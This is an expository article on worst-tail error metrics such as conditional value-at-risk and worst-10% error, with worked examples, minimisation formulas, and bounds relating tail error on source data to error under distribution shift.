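# Worst-tail error metrics for regression and classification under distribution shift

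## What does a worst-tail error metric measure, and what does the average hide?

A worst-tail error metric measures how large a predictive model's errors are on the cases it handles worst. The usual way to score a model is to average its errors over an entire test set. A worst-tail metric averages over only a fixed fraction of the set, the cases with the largest errors. Researchers apply such metrics to regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price or a drug dose, and to classification, where it picks a category. Much of the interest in these metrics arises because people often use a model on a population unlike the one that supplied its training data, and an average over the old population can be a poor guide to the model's errors on the new one.

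A *loss* is the error that a scoring rule assigns to one prediction. Regression commonly uses the squared difference between prediction and truth, and the average of this loss over all cases is the mean squared error (MSE). *Worst-10% error* is the mean loss over the tenth of cases with the highest loss, or worst-10% MSE when the loss is squared error. The *tail size*, written α, can be any fraction, and is 0.1 for the worst tenth. The tail begins at the *loss quantile*, the loss that only a fraction α of cases exceed. Most of the literature calls the mean of the worst α fraction of a loss distribution *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), a term from finance. Other names for it are "expected shortfall" and "superquantile". Some papers give the level as 1 − α, so their CVaR at level 0.9 is the mean loss over the tail with α = 0.1.

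The *source domain* is the population that the training and validation data come from. The *target domain* is the population on which people use or test the model. Distribution shift is any difference between the two.

### Two models with the same MSE

Two models are tested on the same 100 cases. Model A has a squared error of 1 on every case. Model B has a squared error of 0.2 on 90 cases and 8.2 on the other 10, which are of a harder kind. B's squared errors add up to 18 + 82 = 100, the same total as A's, so both models have an MSE of 1.0.

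Now suppose the target domain contains the same two kinds of case, with the same losses, but 30% of its cases are the hard kind. B's MSE becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 8.2 = 2.6, while A's stays at 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, hard kind at 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst-10% MSE | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Worst tenth's share of total error | 10% | 82% |
| MSE, hard kind at 30% | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The loss quantile does even worse than the MSE at telling these models apart. Only ten cases in a hundred have a loss above 0.2 under model B, so B's quantile at α = 0.1 is 0.2. A's is 1, so anyone comparing the models on the quantile alone would pick B. B's quantile would still be 0.2 if the hard cases had losses of 820, because it marks where the tail starts and doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are.

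The share of total error in the table follows from the two averages:

share of the worst tenth = 0.1 × (worst-10% error) ÷ (mean error)

For model B, the worst tenth of cases accounts for 0.1 × 8.2 ÷ 1.0, or 82%, of the total error. When losses cannot be negative, the same formula shows that worst-10% error is at most ten times the mean, because the worst tenth cannot account for more than all of the error. It is also at least the mean, because the worst tenth cannot have a lower average error than the whole set. Model A is at the minimum, and a model with no error on nine tenths of its cases would be at the maximum.

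A ratio well above 1 doesn't by itself indicate a problem. If a model's errors are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread for every kind of case, its worst-10% MSE is about 4.4 times its overall MSE, purely because of chance and squaring. B's ratio of 8.2 is well above that.

Real prediction errors can be very skewed. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, reports absolute errors for predictions of plastic strain in formed sheet metal. In a representative source sample, the mean error was 2.09 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the median of 5.64 × 10⁻⁵. In the target sample, the median was slightly lower (5.03 × 10⁻⁵) but the mean was slightly higher (2.21 × 10⁻⁴), which suggests that the larger errors grew. This is only an illustration, because it compares one sample from each domain.

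### What ordinary training does with hard cases

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. A and B have the same average loss, so ERM could pick either. If B's loss on the easy cases fell from 0.2 to 0.1, its MSE would drop to 0.91 and ERM would pick B, although its loss on the ten hard cases would be unchanged.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe poor performance on some subpopulations as a common outcome of average-case training, and give speech recognisers that fail people with minority accents as one example. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) likewise states that standard methods yield models that predict easy examples accurately but sacrifice performance on hard subpopulations. A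 *subpopulation* here is any part of a population, named or unnamed, that makes up at least a stated fraction of it. Including unnamed groups matters because the hard cases may have something in common that nobody recorded.

The best model for the average and the best model for the tail can differ even when the modeller knows the true probabilities. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give an example with two classes whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the class that occurred. Forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest average loss. A tail objective with a fixed threshold counts only the part of each loss above that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the best forecast moves to about 0.61 and 0.39. This reduces the loss when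 the unlikely class occurs from 1.61 to 0.93, but raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.59. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a large error would do.

"Tail" also has other meanings in this literature. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use it for facts that appear rarely in training text. They report one medical test in which open-source language models missed about 60% of the rare diseases present, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) is about extreme values of the data, such as unusual river flows, and warns that standard error metrics can understate error there because the extremes hold little of the total probability. Rare cases are often hard, but not always, and common cases can be hard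 too. Worst-10% error ranks cases by loss alone, however rare or extreme they are.

### From portfolios to predictions

The metric began as a tool for investors. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999; published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000) starts from value-at-risk, the finance name for the loss quantile. For a chosen probability, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, value-at-risk is the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with that probability. Conditional value-at-risk is the expected loss when the loss exceeds that amount.

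"Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk" raises two objections to value-at-risk. It can rate a combination of two portfolios as riskier than the sum of their separate risks, even though diversification is supposed to reduce risk. It is also hard to minimise, since it can have many local minima. The paper's main contribution is a practical method that minimises conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and yields value-at-risk as a by-product.

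When losses follow a normal distribution, CVaR equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 1.755 for the worst tenth). Among portfolios with the same expected return, the one with the least variance then also has the least CVaR, so measuring the tail adds nothing. Squared prediction errors, however, cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. Their mean and spread do not determine how large the worst tenth are, which is one reason to measure the tail separately.

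Rockafellar and Uryasev expected their work on conditional value-at-risk to have uses outside finance. Their follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extended the treatment to distributions that arise from scenarios and finite samples. This extension makes the measure easier to use for scoring a model, because a test set is a finite sample.

Machine learning researchers adopted the idea piecemeal. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, lists a 2008 conference paper that recast a form of support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, as CVaR minimisation. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) cites reinforcement learning work from 2014 and 2015, but still calls the literature on CVaR in statistical learning limited. Löhr and colleagues also mention a 2017 training loss that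 averages the k largest losses in a sample, which is worst-tail error under another name, and a 2019 proposal for measuring fairness.

In finance, the loss distribution covers the possible outcomes of one portfolio. For a model, it could cover the possible outcomes for one input or the losses on many different cases. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes using losses on many cases as standard practice in risk-averse machine learning. The tail then includes both cases that the model handles poorly and cases where the prediction was ordinary but the outcome was unlucky.

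Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) linked tail error to distribution shift. It trains a model to minimise the highest average loss over a set of possible populations. Duchi and Namkoong show that guarding against such shifts is equivalent to controlling the tail of the loss on the source domain, with CVaR as a limiting case of their family of objectives. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) extends this connection to an existing linear regression technique that penalises the part of the error that varies with the environment the data came from. It replaces the average in that penalty with a CVaR, which gives more weight to shifts that are large but rare in the training data.

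### How the target can differ from the source

In an *input shift* (or covariate shift), the target domain has a different mix of inputs than the training data, but any given input leads to the same outcomes as before. A *label shift* changes how common each outcome is, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before, as when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms. Researchers treat label shift as a separate problem. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) evaluates methods on their accuracy in the target domain and on how closely they recover its class proportions.

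A *relation shift* (many papers call it Y|X-shift or concept shift) changes the distribution of outcomes for a given input. For example, two people with the same job and schooling may earn quite different incomes in California and Puerto Rico, and reweighting the Californians in a dataset cannot reproduce that difference.

The two-model example has a *subpopulation shift*, in which the same kinds of case appear in new proportions. This type of shift overlaps with the others. If the inputs identify which kind a case is, the change in proportions is an input shift. If they don't, the same inputs come with different outcomes, and the change looks, from the inputs alone, like a relation shift.

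Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much each type of shift contributes in tabular data. In one test, they trained classifiers on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied them in Puerto Rico. Their baseline model's accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points, and they attribute 89% of the fall to a change in the relation between inputs and income. For comparison, they created an age shift within California, with younger people making up 80% of the source data and 20% of the target data. Accuracy fell by a similar 11.2 points, but none of that fall was due to a change in the relation.

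Across many model configurations, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy under the age shift, but 19% under the shift to Puerto Rico. Among 169 source-target pairs where accuracy dropped by more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues attributed more than half of the loss to a changed relation between features and outcome in 87.2% of cases, although their introduction gives 80% as the share of drops "primarily" caused by this change. They suspect that missing features are the reason. A census table leaves out local economic conditions, for example, whereas a photograph usually contains enough information to identify the object in it. These percentages come from a few census and traffic datasets and may not hold for other tabular data.

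Both types of shift can occur together in regression. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) uses data from a public contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. It trains a small network on the largest of 180 enzyme families and tests it on each of the other 179. Its error bound separates the contribution of the shift in inputs from that of the shift in the relation between inputs and temperature.

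### Tail error on the source and on the target

People compute worst-tail error on either domain, and the number answers a different question in each.

Computed on source data, a worst-tail metric tests how sensitive a finished model is to a change in the mix of cases. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, look for the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share, α, of the data and are defined by attributes the evaluator picks. Their motivating case is a model that predicts doses of Warfarin, a blood thinner. Its squared error varies much more across groups defined by age and race together than across groups defined by either one alone, so checking each attribute separately would miss the patients with the largest errors. To cover patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α at 5%, the share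 of the smallest such group in the data. The calculation uses no target data. Under certain shifts the result is an upper bound on the model's average error in the target, but a relation shift can produce losses that the source data never contained.

Worst-tail error on target data is measured after the shift has happened, and it describes how badly the model does on the cases it serves worst where it is in use. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) tests regression models of Californian house prices under a geographical shift. In a test of that kind, worst-10% error on the target data would be the average error on the tenth of homes in the target area whose prices the model gets most wrong.

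Model B shows how much the two readings can differ. In the source, where the hard kind makes up 10% of cases, the worst-10% MSE of 8.2 indicates that the average could rise steeply if the mix changed. In the target, where the hard kind makes up 30%, the worst tenth consists entirely of hard cases, so worst-10% MSE is still 8.2. An analyst who compared only the tail figures for the two domains would miss the rise in MSE from 1.0 to 2.6.

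## How is worst-10% error computed?

Model B's test set made the arithmetic easy, because a tenth of 100 cases is a whole number. Test sets of other sizes need a rule for the case that straddles the edge of the tail. For n test cases and tail size α, the procedure is:

1. Compute the loss on every case.
2. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
3. Add up the top αn losses. If αn is not a whole number, count the last case only for the leftover fraction.
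4. Divide the sum by αn.

Suppose a test set has 25 cases and the losses are squared errors. The four largest are 9, 6, 4 and 3, and all 25 add up to 50, so the MSE is 2. A tenth of 25 is 2.5, so the tail consists of the two worst cases and half of the third:

worst-10% error = (9 + 6 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 2.5 = 6.8

Rounding the tail to two cases would give 7.5, and rounding it to three would give 6.33. A rounded metric also jumps when a small change in α adds another case to the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the fractional version has no such jumps. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) work through a similar example with six equally likely outcomes and a tail size of 5/12, which again makes 2.5 cases. They give the two largest losses a weight of 2/5 each and the third largest a weight of 1/5.

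If αn is 1 or less, the tail covers no more than one case, so worst-10% error on a test set of ten or fewer cases is the largest loss. The procedure also works when cases have unequal weights, such as when an analyst reweights source data to resemble a target distribution. The analyst then adds cases in order of decreasing loss until their share of the total weight reaches α.

### The minimisation formula

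Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same number without any sorting. Pick a threshold η, and let the excess of a case be the amount by which its loss is above η, or zero if its loss is below. Then compute

F(η) = η + (1/α) × (mean excess over all n cases)

The lowest value that F reaches, over all choices of η, is the tail error. In the example, dividing the mean excess by 0.1 is the same as dividing the total excess by 2.5:

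| η | Total excess | F(η) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 3 + 4.0 = 7.0 |
| 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 2.8 = 6.8 |
| 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 2.0 = 7.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9.0 |

The minimum is 6.8, at η = 4. To see why it falls there, consider what happens when η rises by a small amount. The first term of F rises by that amount. The excess of every case above η falls by the same amount, so the second term falls by (share of cases above η) ÷ α times as much. The slope of F is therefore

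1 − (share of cases above η) ÷ α

When η is between 3 and 4, three of the 25 cases have losses above it, a share of 0.12, so the slope of F is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. When η is between 4 and 6, only two do, a share of 0.08, and the slope is +0.2. F therefore changes from falling to rising at η = 4, the loss quantile, where the share of losses above η drops below α.

At that point, the formula multiplies the 2.5 cases in the tail by a loss of 4 to get 10, then adds the excesses of 5 and 2 for the two cases with larger losses. The total is 17, which correctly matches the sorted sum. The third case has no excess, so its half share needs no special treatment.

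When αn is a whole number, F reaches its minimum over a range of thresholds instead of at a single point. With α = 0.08, the tail is exactly two cases and every η from 4 to 6 gives 7.5, so the tail error is unique even though the threshold is not. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that, in general, a function's minimum value tends to change smoothly as the problem changes, while the point where the function reaches it can jump. The quantile is harder to work with than the tail mean because the tail mean is the minimum value and the quantile is the point where F reaches it.

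Sorting is simpler for scoring a finished model, but the formula is more useful in training because an optimiser can adjust η and the model's parameters together without working out which cases are currently in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that if the loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no local minima to get stuck in), then F is convex in the parameters and η jointly. This result covers linear regression with squared error. It doesn't cover neural networks, which can still be trained with the formula but without the guarantee of convexity.

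### Why "the mean of losses above the quantile" can be wrong

A common shorthand defines worst-10% error as the mean of the losses above the 90% quantile of the losses. This is correct for a continuous distribution, where no single loss value has positive probability. On a test set, each observed loss does, so the result can depend on whether losses equal to the quantile are included. The quantile in the example is 4, since two of the 25 cases (8%) exceed it and at least three (12%) exceed any lower value. The mean loss is 7.5 for cases strictly above 4 and 6.33 for cases at or above 4. The correct figure lies between these two means, as Rockafellar and Uryasev proved it always does unless two of the three values are equal.

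Ties widen the gap between worst-10% error and the means taken above the 90% quantile. If 25 cases have losses of one 9, ten 4s and fourteen 1s, the worst 10% is the 9 and one and a half of the 4s, so worst-10% error is (9 + 1.5 × 4) ÷ 2.5 = 6.0. The quantile is 4. The mean of the losses strictly above it is 9, and the mean of those at or above it is 49 ÷ 11 = 4.45. If the five worst cases all had a loss of 9, no loss would exceed the quantile, and the mean strictly above it would be undefined. Losses that take only a few values, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, produce many ties.

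The correct value is a weighted average of the quantile and the mean strictly above it. In the example with ties, 1.5 of the 2.5 tail cases sit at the quantile, so the quantile gets a weight of 0.6:

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

A measure of risk ought never to be higher for a sum of losses than for the parts added together, but the "at or above" shorthand can break this property. Suppose a model predicts two quantities for each of 25 cases, and the loss on a case is the sum of its two errors. The first error is 10 on two cases and zero elsewhere. The second is 10 on two different cases and zero elsewhere. Each error has a quantile of 0, so its "at or above" mean is the average over all 25 cases, which is 0.8. The combined loss is 10 on four cases, so its quantile and its "at or above" mean are both 10, over six times the sum of the two parts. Worst-10% error computed properly always has the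 property, and here it is 8 for each part and 10 for the total.

This property is one of several that define a *coherent* risk measure. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions of expected shortfall then in use. Most agree for continuous losses, but they can differ when the loss distribution has jumps, and some lose coherence. One definition stays coherent for every distribution. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that, "contrary to popular belief", the tail mean is not in general an average of the outcomes above the quantile.

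### Quantile, maximum, RMSE and spectral measures

A single bad case affects other summaries of the same 25 losses differently. The table shows how each one changes when the largest loss doubles from 9 to 18 and the other losses stay the same.

| Statistic | What it ignores | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss quantile (α = 0.1) | How large the losses beyond it are | 4 | 4 | none |
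| RMSE | Nothing, but the tail is diluted by all other cases | 1.41 | 1.54 | +9% |
| Half mean, half worst-10% error | Nothing | 4.4 | 6.38 | +45% |
| Worst-10% error | Everything outside the tail | 6.8 | 10.4 | +53% |
| Maximum | Everything but one case | 9 | 18 | +100% |

The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but RMSE always ranks models in the same order as MSE, so it cannot separate A from B either. The maximum error is the strictest measure and the least stable, because it depends on a single case and tends to rise as the test set grows.

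The loss quantile is one point on the sorted list of losses. Worst-10% error is the average of the quantiles at every tail size between 0 and 0.1, one of the equivalent forms that Li and colleagues use. The gap between the two depends on the shape of the tail. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derived formulas for both in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the mean loss in the tail is the quantile plus the overall mean, so worst-10% error is 3.3 times the mean loss. If they follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the tail mean is a fixed multiple of the quantile at every tail size, and that multiple is 2 when the shape parameter is 2.

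Sarykalin and colleagues argue that the quantile's insensitivity to extreme losses can also be an advantage. It protects against losses that the data or the model describe poorly, and quantile estimates vary less from sample to sample. For a predictive model, a wrong label in a test case poses a similar danger. If the 18 in the table were a typing error, the quantile would be the only one of the five statistics it didn't affect.

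The third row of the table is a simple *spectral risk measure*, a weighted average of the sorted losses in which a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. The mean, which weights all losses equally, is also a spectral risk measure, as is worst-10% error, which weights the worst tenth equally and gives the rest no weight. The quantile doesn't qualify, because it gives full weight to one loss and none to the larger ones. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest a mixture of tail means at several levels when the extreme tail is hard to model. However, someone has to choose the mixture's weights, and it is harder to explain than "the average error on the worst tenth".

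### Absolute error, squared error and the two meanings of α

For any one model, absolute and squared error put the same cases in the tail, because a larger absolute error always has a larger square. The three worst absolute errors in the example are 3, 2.45 and 2. The third has half weight, so worst-10% absolute error is (3 + 2.45 + 1) ÷ 2.5 = 2.58. The square root of the worst-10% squared error, 6.8, is 2.61, so neither metric can be calculated from the other.

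The choice of error measure can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose the tail is two cases, and model C has absolute errors of 5 and 1 on its worst two while model D has 4 and 3. C has the lower mean absolute error in the tail (3 against 3.5), but D has the lower mean squared error (12.5 against 13). Relative error, unlike these two, can also change which cases are in the tail, because a ten-minute miss is a far larger relative error for a job that runs for a minute than for one that runs all day.

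Papers often use α for the level of CVaR, but some mean the tail size and others the confidence level. Li and colleagues use it for the tail size, as here. Rockafellar and Uryasev use it for the confidence level, as do Norton and colleagues. Sarykalin and colleagues also use it for the confidence level, but they print one formula, taken from earlier work by Acerbi, that holds only if α is the tail size. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) uses α for the tail size but measures a pension saver's final wealth, so the bad tail is the low one and a larger CVaR is better.

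If someone enters α using the wrong convention, the code averages the worst 90% of cases instead of the worst 10%. In the example, that average could be at most 2.2, barely above the MSE of 2. A "worst-10%" error that never exceeds 1.11 times the mean (1 ÷ 0.9) is a good sign of this mistake.

### The curve over α and its inverse

A tenth is not the right tail size for every purpose. Computing tail error at every tail fraction α gives a curve that starts at the maximum loss and never rises, reaching the mean loss at α = 1.

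| Tail size | 4% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 16% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the tail | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| Tail error | 9 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.33 | 5.5 | 2 |

When tail error is plotted against tail size α, the curves of two models can cross. On absolute error, model D does better than model C if the tail is only the worst case (4 against 5) but worse if it is the worst two. Someone who picks a single tail size after seeing the results can sometimes choose which model wins, so it is better to fix α beforehand or publish the whole curve.

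The curve can also be read in reverse, to find the smallest tail whose mean error stays within a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 6. The worst three cases average 6.33, which is too high, and the worst four average 5.5. Adding a third of the fourth case to the worst three gives (9 + 6 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3.33 = 6, so the smallest tail is 3.33 cases out of 25, or 13.3%. Every larger tail has a mean below 6.

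Risk theorists call this quantity the *buffered probability of exceedance* (bPOE). Norton and colleagues describe it as roughly the proportion of worst outcomes that average to the threshold. The ordinary probability of exceedance counts only the cases above the threshold. One case in the example has a loss above 6, so that probability is 4%, and it would stay at 4% if the loss of 9 became 900. The bPOE would rise, because more moderate cases could be included before the average fell to the threshold. For exponentially distributed losses, bPOE is e (about 2.7) times the ordinary probability, as long as the threshold is at least the mean.

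It has its own minimisation formula. For an acceptable error x, bPOE is the lowest value of

(mean excess over γ) ÷ (x − γ)

over all thresholds γ below x. With x = 6 and γ = 3, the mean excess is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4, and 0.4 ÷ 3 = 0.133, the same 13.3%. As before, the best threshold is a loss quantile, this time the one that marks off the worst 13.3%.

Norton and colleagues found an advantage to fixing the loss threshold rather than the tail size. When analysts must assume a distribution for portfolio returns, the portfolio that minimises bPOE at a given threshold is the same for a class of distributions that includes the normal, the logistic and Student's t, whereas the portfolio that minimises CVaR at a given level depends on which distribution they assume. This result may not apply to trained models, whose losses rarely follow such distributions.

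Li and colleagues' "certificate of robustness", α*, is the same inversion. The evaluator sets a maximum acceptable loss, and α* is the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case average loss stays within that limit. A small α* means the model performs acceptably even on small subpopulations, while a large one means it can fail on groups that make up most of the data. Li and colleagues apply the calculation to conditional risk, the expected loss for cases that share given attributes, rather than to single losses as in the example, so the two versions generally give different numbers for the same model.

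The inverse has no solution if the acceptable error is below the overall mean, because even the full test set averages more than that. If the acceptable error equals the largest loss, the solution is ambiguous, because any tail of one case or less averages exactly that loss. Norton and colleagues mention that bPOE has upper and lower variants, which agree for continuous distributions.

### Tails sorted by target value or importance

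Some papers use "tail" to mean a group of cases that they pick by something other than loss. The error on such a group is a different quantity, but the group's mean loss can never be higher than that of the worst-loss tail of the same size.

*Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) groups records by actual score instead of by error size. It predicts assignment scores in a university course from students' exchanges with an AI tutor, using 175 records, one per student per semester. Of these scores, 91.4% were above 90 out of 100. Gradient boosting had the lowest overall error of the models, and 62.1% of its total absolute error came from the quarter of records with the lowest scores (45 records, or 25.7%). Its mean absolute error by quarter, from the lowest scores to the highest, was 7.30, 0.91, 1.04 and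 2.74 points. The 45 records with the largest errors must account for at least 62.1% of the total, because no other 45 records can have a larger combined error.

The same data show how sorting by outcome can change which model looks best. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, had a higher overall error than boosting (3.33 against 3.02) but a lower one in the bottom quarter (6.37 against 7.30). Even predicting the average score for everyone did better there than boosting, with an error of 6.67. The average score (94.8) was below the median (96.2), so this constant prediction was closer to low scores than the median would have been, even though it did nothing to identify struggling students. In the top quarter it did worse than boosting (3.97 against 2.74). A tail sorted by loss would include large errors at both ends, so shifting all predictions towards one end would reduce the tail error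 only if the worst errors were at that end.

In imbalanced regression, where a few target values are rare and many are common, researchers usually report error separately by how common the target value was in training. The "few-shot" region contains values with fewer than 20 training samples. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, criticise these cut-offs as arbitrary for continuous targets and prefer balanced mean absolute error (MAE). This metric divides the target's range into bins of equal width and averages the MAE of each bin, so every bin counts equally regardless of how many cases it contains.

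On a dataset of PM10, a form of particulate air pollution, a neural network had an overall MAE of 54.7, a few-shot MAE of 291.9 and a balanced MAE of 242.1. For the most extreme pollution levels, it was barely better than always predicting the median. But rare values aren't always the hardest to predict. When the same type of network estimated heart rate, its error was higher in the medium-shot region (6.35) than in the few-shot region (5.76), which had fewer training samples. Balanced MAE suits a health agency that needs accurate readings across the full range of pollution. Worst-10% error would also include ordinary days on which the model wrongly predicted a dangerous peak.

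Sorting by importance can select almost the opposite cases from sorting by loss. *TARE* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions of how long jobs will run on three supercomputers. It ranks jobs by resource usage, which is the number of machines requested multiplied by the actual running time. The top tenth of jobs consumed 81% to 87% of all resources. The paper scores each prediction by the ratio between predicted and actual time, with 1 for a perfect match. On a plain average over jobs, a machine learning model (XGBoost) scored higher than the time limits users requested on all three systems. On a geometric mean weighted by resource usage, the users' limits scored higher on all three. On the system named Mira, the model scored 0.67 and the users' limits 0.59 on the plain average, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 on the weighted mean.

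Users' time estimates were least accurate for the smallest jobs, for which they often requested far more time than needed. On the Eagle system, their weighted accuracy was 0.009 for the tenth of jobs that used the fewest resources, a typical error of about a hundredfold, and 0.501 for the tenth that used the most. The worst tenth of their estimates by ratio error would probably consist mostly of small jobs that have little effect on scheduling. In simulations, Xiao and colleagues used the requested time for the tenth of jobs that looked largest at submission and the model's prediction for the rest, which cut average waiting time by up to 8%. An evaluator can include such priorities in the loss before sorting by it, for instance by multiplying each job's error by the resources it uses.

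## What does tail error on the source domain promise about a shifted target?

A model's average error in the target domain can't exceed its tail error on the source domain, as long as no kind of case becomes too much more common in the target. The *density ratio* of a kind of case is its share of the target divided by its share of the source. In the two-model example, the hard kind grows from 10% of cases to 30%, a density ratio of 3, and the easy kind shrinks from 90% to 70%, a ratio of about 0.78.

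If the target density is never more than 10 times the source density, the target MSE is at most the MSE on the worst 10% of the source distribution. More generally, if the target-to-source density ratio is at most 1/α, the target's mean loss is at most the source tail error at α.

### The dual form and its proof

The ceiling on the target's mean loss comes from the dual form of CVaR. The source CVaR at tail size α equals the highest mean loss over all populations whose density ratio to the source is at most 1/α.

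For the proof, write L for the loss on a case and w for its density ratio. Weighting every source case by w reproduces the target's mix, so the target's mean loss is the source average of w × L. The ratios are never negative, and they average 1 over the source because the target's shares add up to 100%. For any threshold η,

target mean loss = η + mean of w × (L − η) ≤ η + (1/α) × (mean excess over η)

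The inequality holds because a case with a loss below η adds nothing positive to the middle expression, and a case with a loss above η adds at most 1/α times the excess. The right-hand side is F(η) from Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. The minimum of F is the tail error, so the target's mean loss cannot exceed the tail error.

A population reaches the ceiling if its ratio is 1/α for every case above the loss quantile, 0 for every case below it, and whatever brings the average to 1 for cases exactly at the quantile. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting and explains that it is always possible because cases above the quantile make up at most α of the source, and cases at or above it make up at least α. The mean loss of this population is the tail error.

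In the earlier example with 25 losses, each case has a 4% share of the source, so it can have at most a 40% share of a target whose ratios stay within 10. The worst such target gives 40% each to the losses of 9 and 6 and the remaining 20% to the loss of 4. Its mean loss is 3.6 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 6.8, which equals the worst-10% error on the source.

The populations in the theorem are also the subpopulations that make up at least α of the source. Li and colleagues define a subpopulation as one part of a mixture:

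source = a × (subpopulation) + (1 − a) × (everyone else)

where a is at least α. Nobody else's share can be negative, so no kind of case can be more than 1/a times as common in the subpopulation as in the source. The argument also runs backwards. If a population's density ratio never exceeds 1/α, then taking α times that population out of the source leaves every kind of case with a share of zero or more, and what is left is "everyone else". Worst-10% error therefore covers every group that makes up a tenth or more of the source, whether or not anybody has named it.

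### From the target's mean to the target's tail

Model B's largest density ratio is 3, so the tightest ceiling on its target MSE is its worst-33% error in the source. The worst third of source cases consists of all the hard cases and enough easy ones to fill the remaining 23.3%:

(0.1 × 8.2 + 0.233 × 0.2) ÷ 0.333 = 2.6

This is exactly the target MSE. Worst-10% error, at 8.2, is also a valid ceiling, but it is more than three times the target MSE. The match is exact because B's easy cases all have the same loss, so it doesn't matter which of them the target includes. If losses varied more, a real target would usually include some of the easiest cases, and its MSE would be below the ceiling.

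A similar argument limits the target's own tail error. Suppose no density ratio exceeds r. The worst fraction α of the target is itself a population, and no kind of case is more than 1/α times as common in it as in the whole target. No kind can then be more than r/α times as common in it as in the source. Applying the dual form to that population gives

target tail error at α ≤ source tail error at α/r

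For model B, with α = 0.1 and r = 3, the bound on the target's worst-10% error is the source's worst-3.3% error, and both are 8.2. For the 25 losses, with r = 2, the target's worst-10% error can be no higher than the source's worst-5% error, which is (9 + 0.25 × 6) ÷ 1.25 = 8.4. With r = 2.5, the source tail is a single case and the bound is 9, the largest loss in the set. As r grows, the guarantee soon depends on very few test cases, because it uses a source tail r times smaller than the target tail of interest.

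The ceiling on the mean can also be used to find the minimum size of a shift. In the earlier example, the worst 13.3% of source cases had an average squared error of 6. If the target MSE is 6, then, ignoring sampling error, some kind of case must be at least 1 ÷ 0.133 = 7.5 times as common in the target as in the source.

Both ceilings need only the losses to be comparable across domains, since any two cases with the same loss are interchangeable in the proof. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds one loss distribution's CVaR using another's, given a limit at each loss value on the gap between their cumulative distribution functions (the share of cases with a loss at or below that value). Unless the loss has a maximum, the limit has to shrink towards zero for very large losses. If it allowed a gap of two percentage points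 everywhere, the top 2% of target losses could be of any size and the ceiling would be infinite.

### Cases and outcomes that the source never contained

If a kind of case never appears in the source, its density ratio is infinite, so source tail error cannot bound the target error at any tail size. Suppose 5% of target cases are of a new kind, on which model B has a squared error of 200, and the other 95% have the same mix as the source. The target MSE is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.95. This is above the largest loss in the source, 8.2, and therefore above the source worst-10% error.

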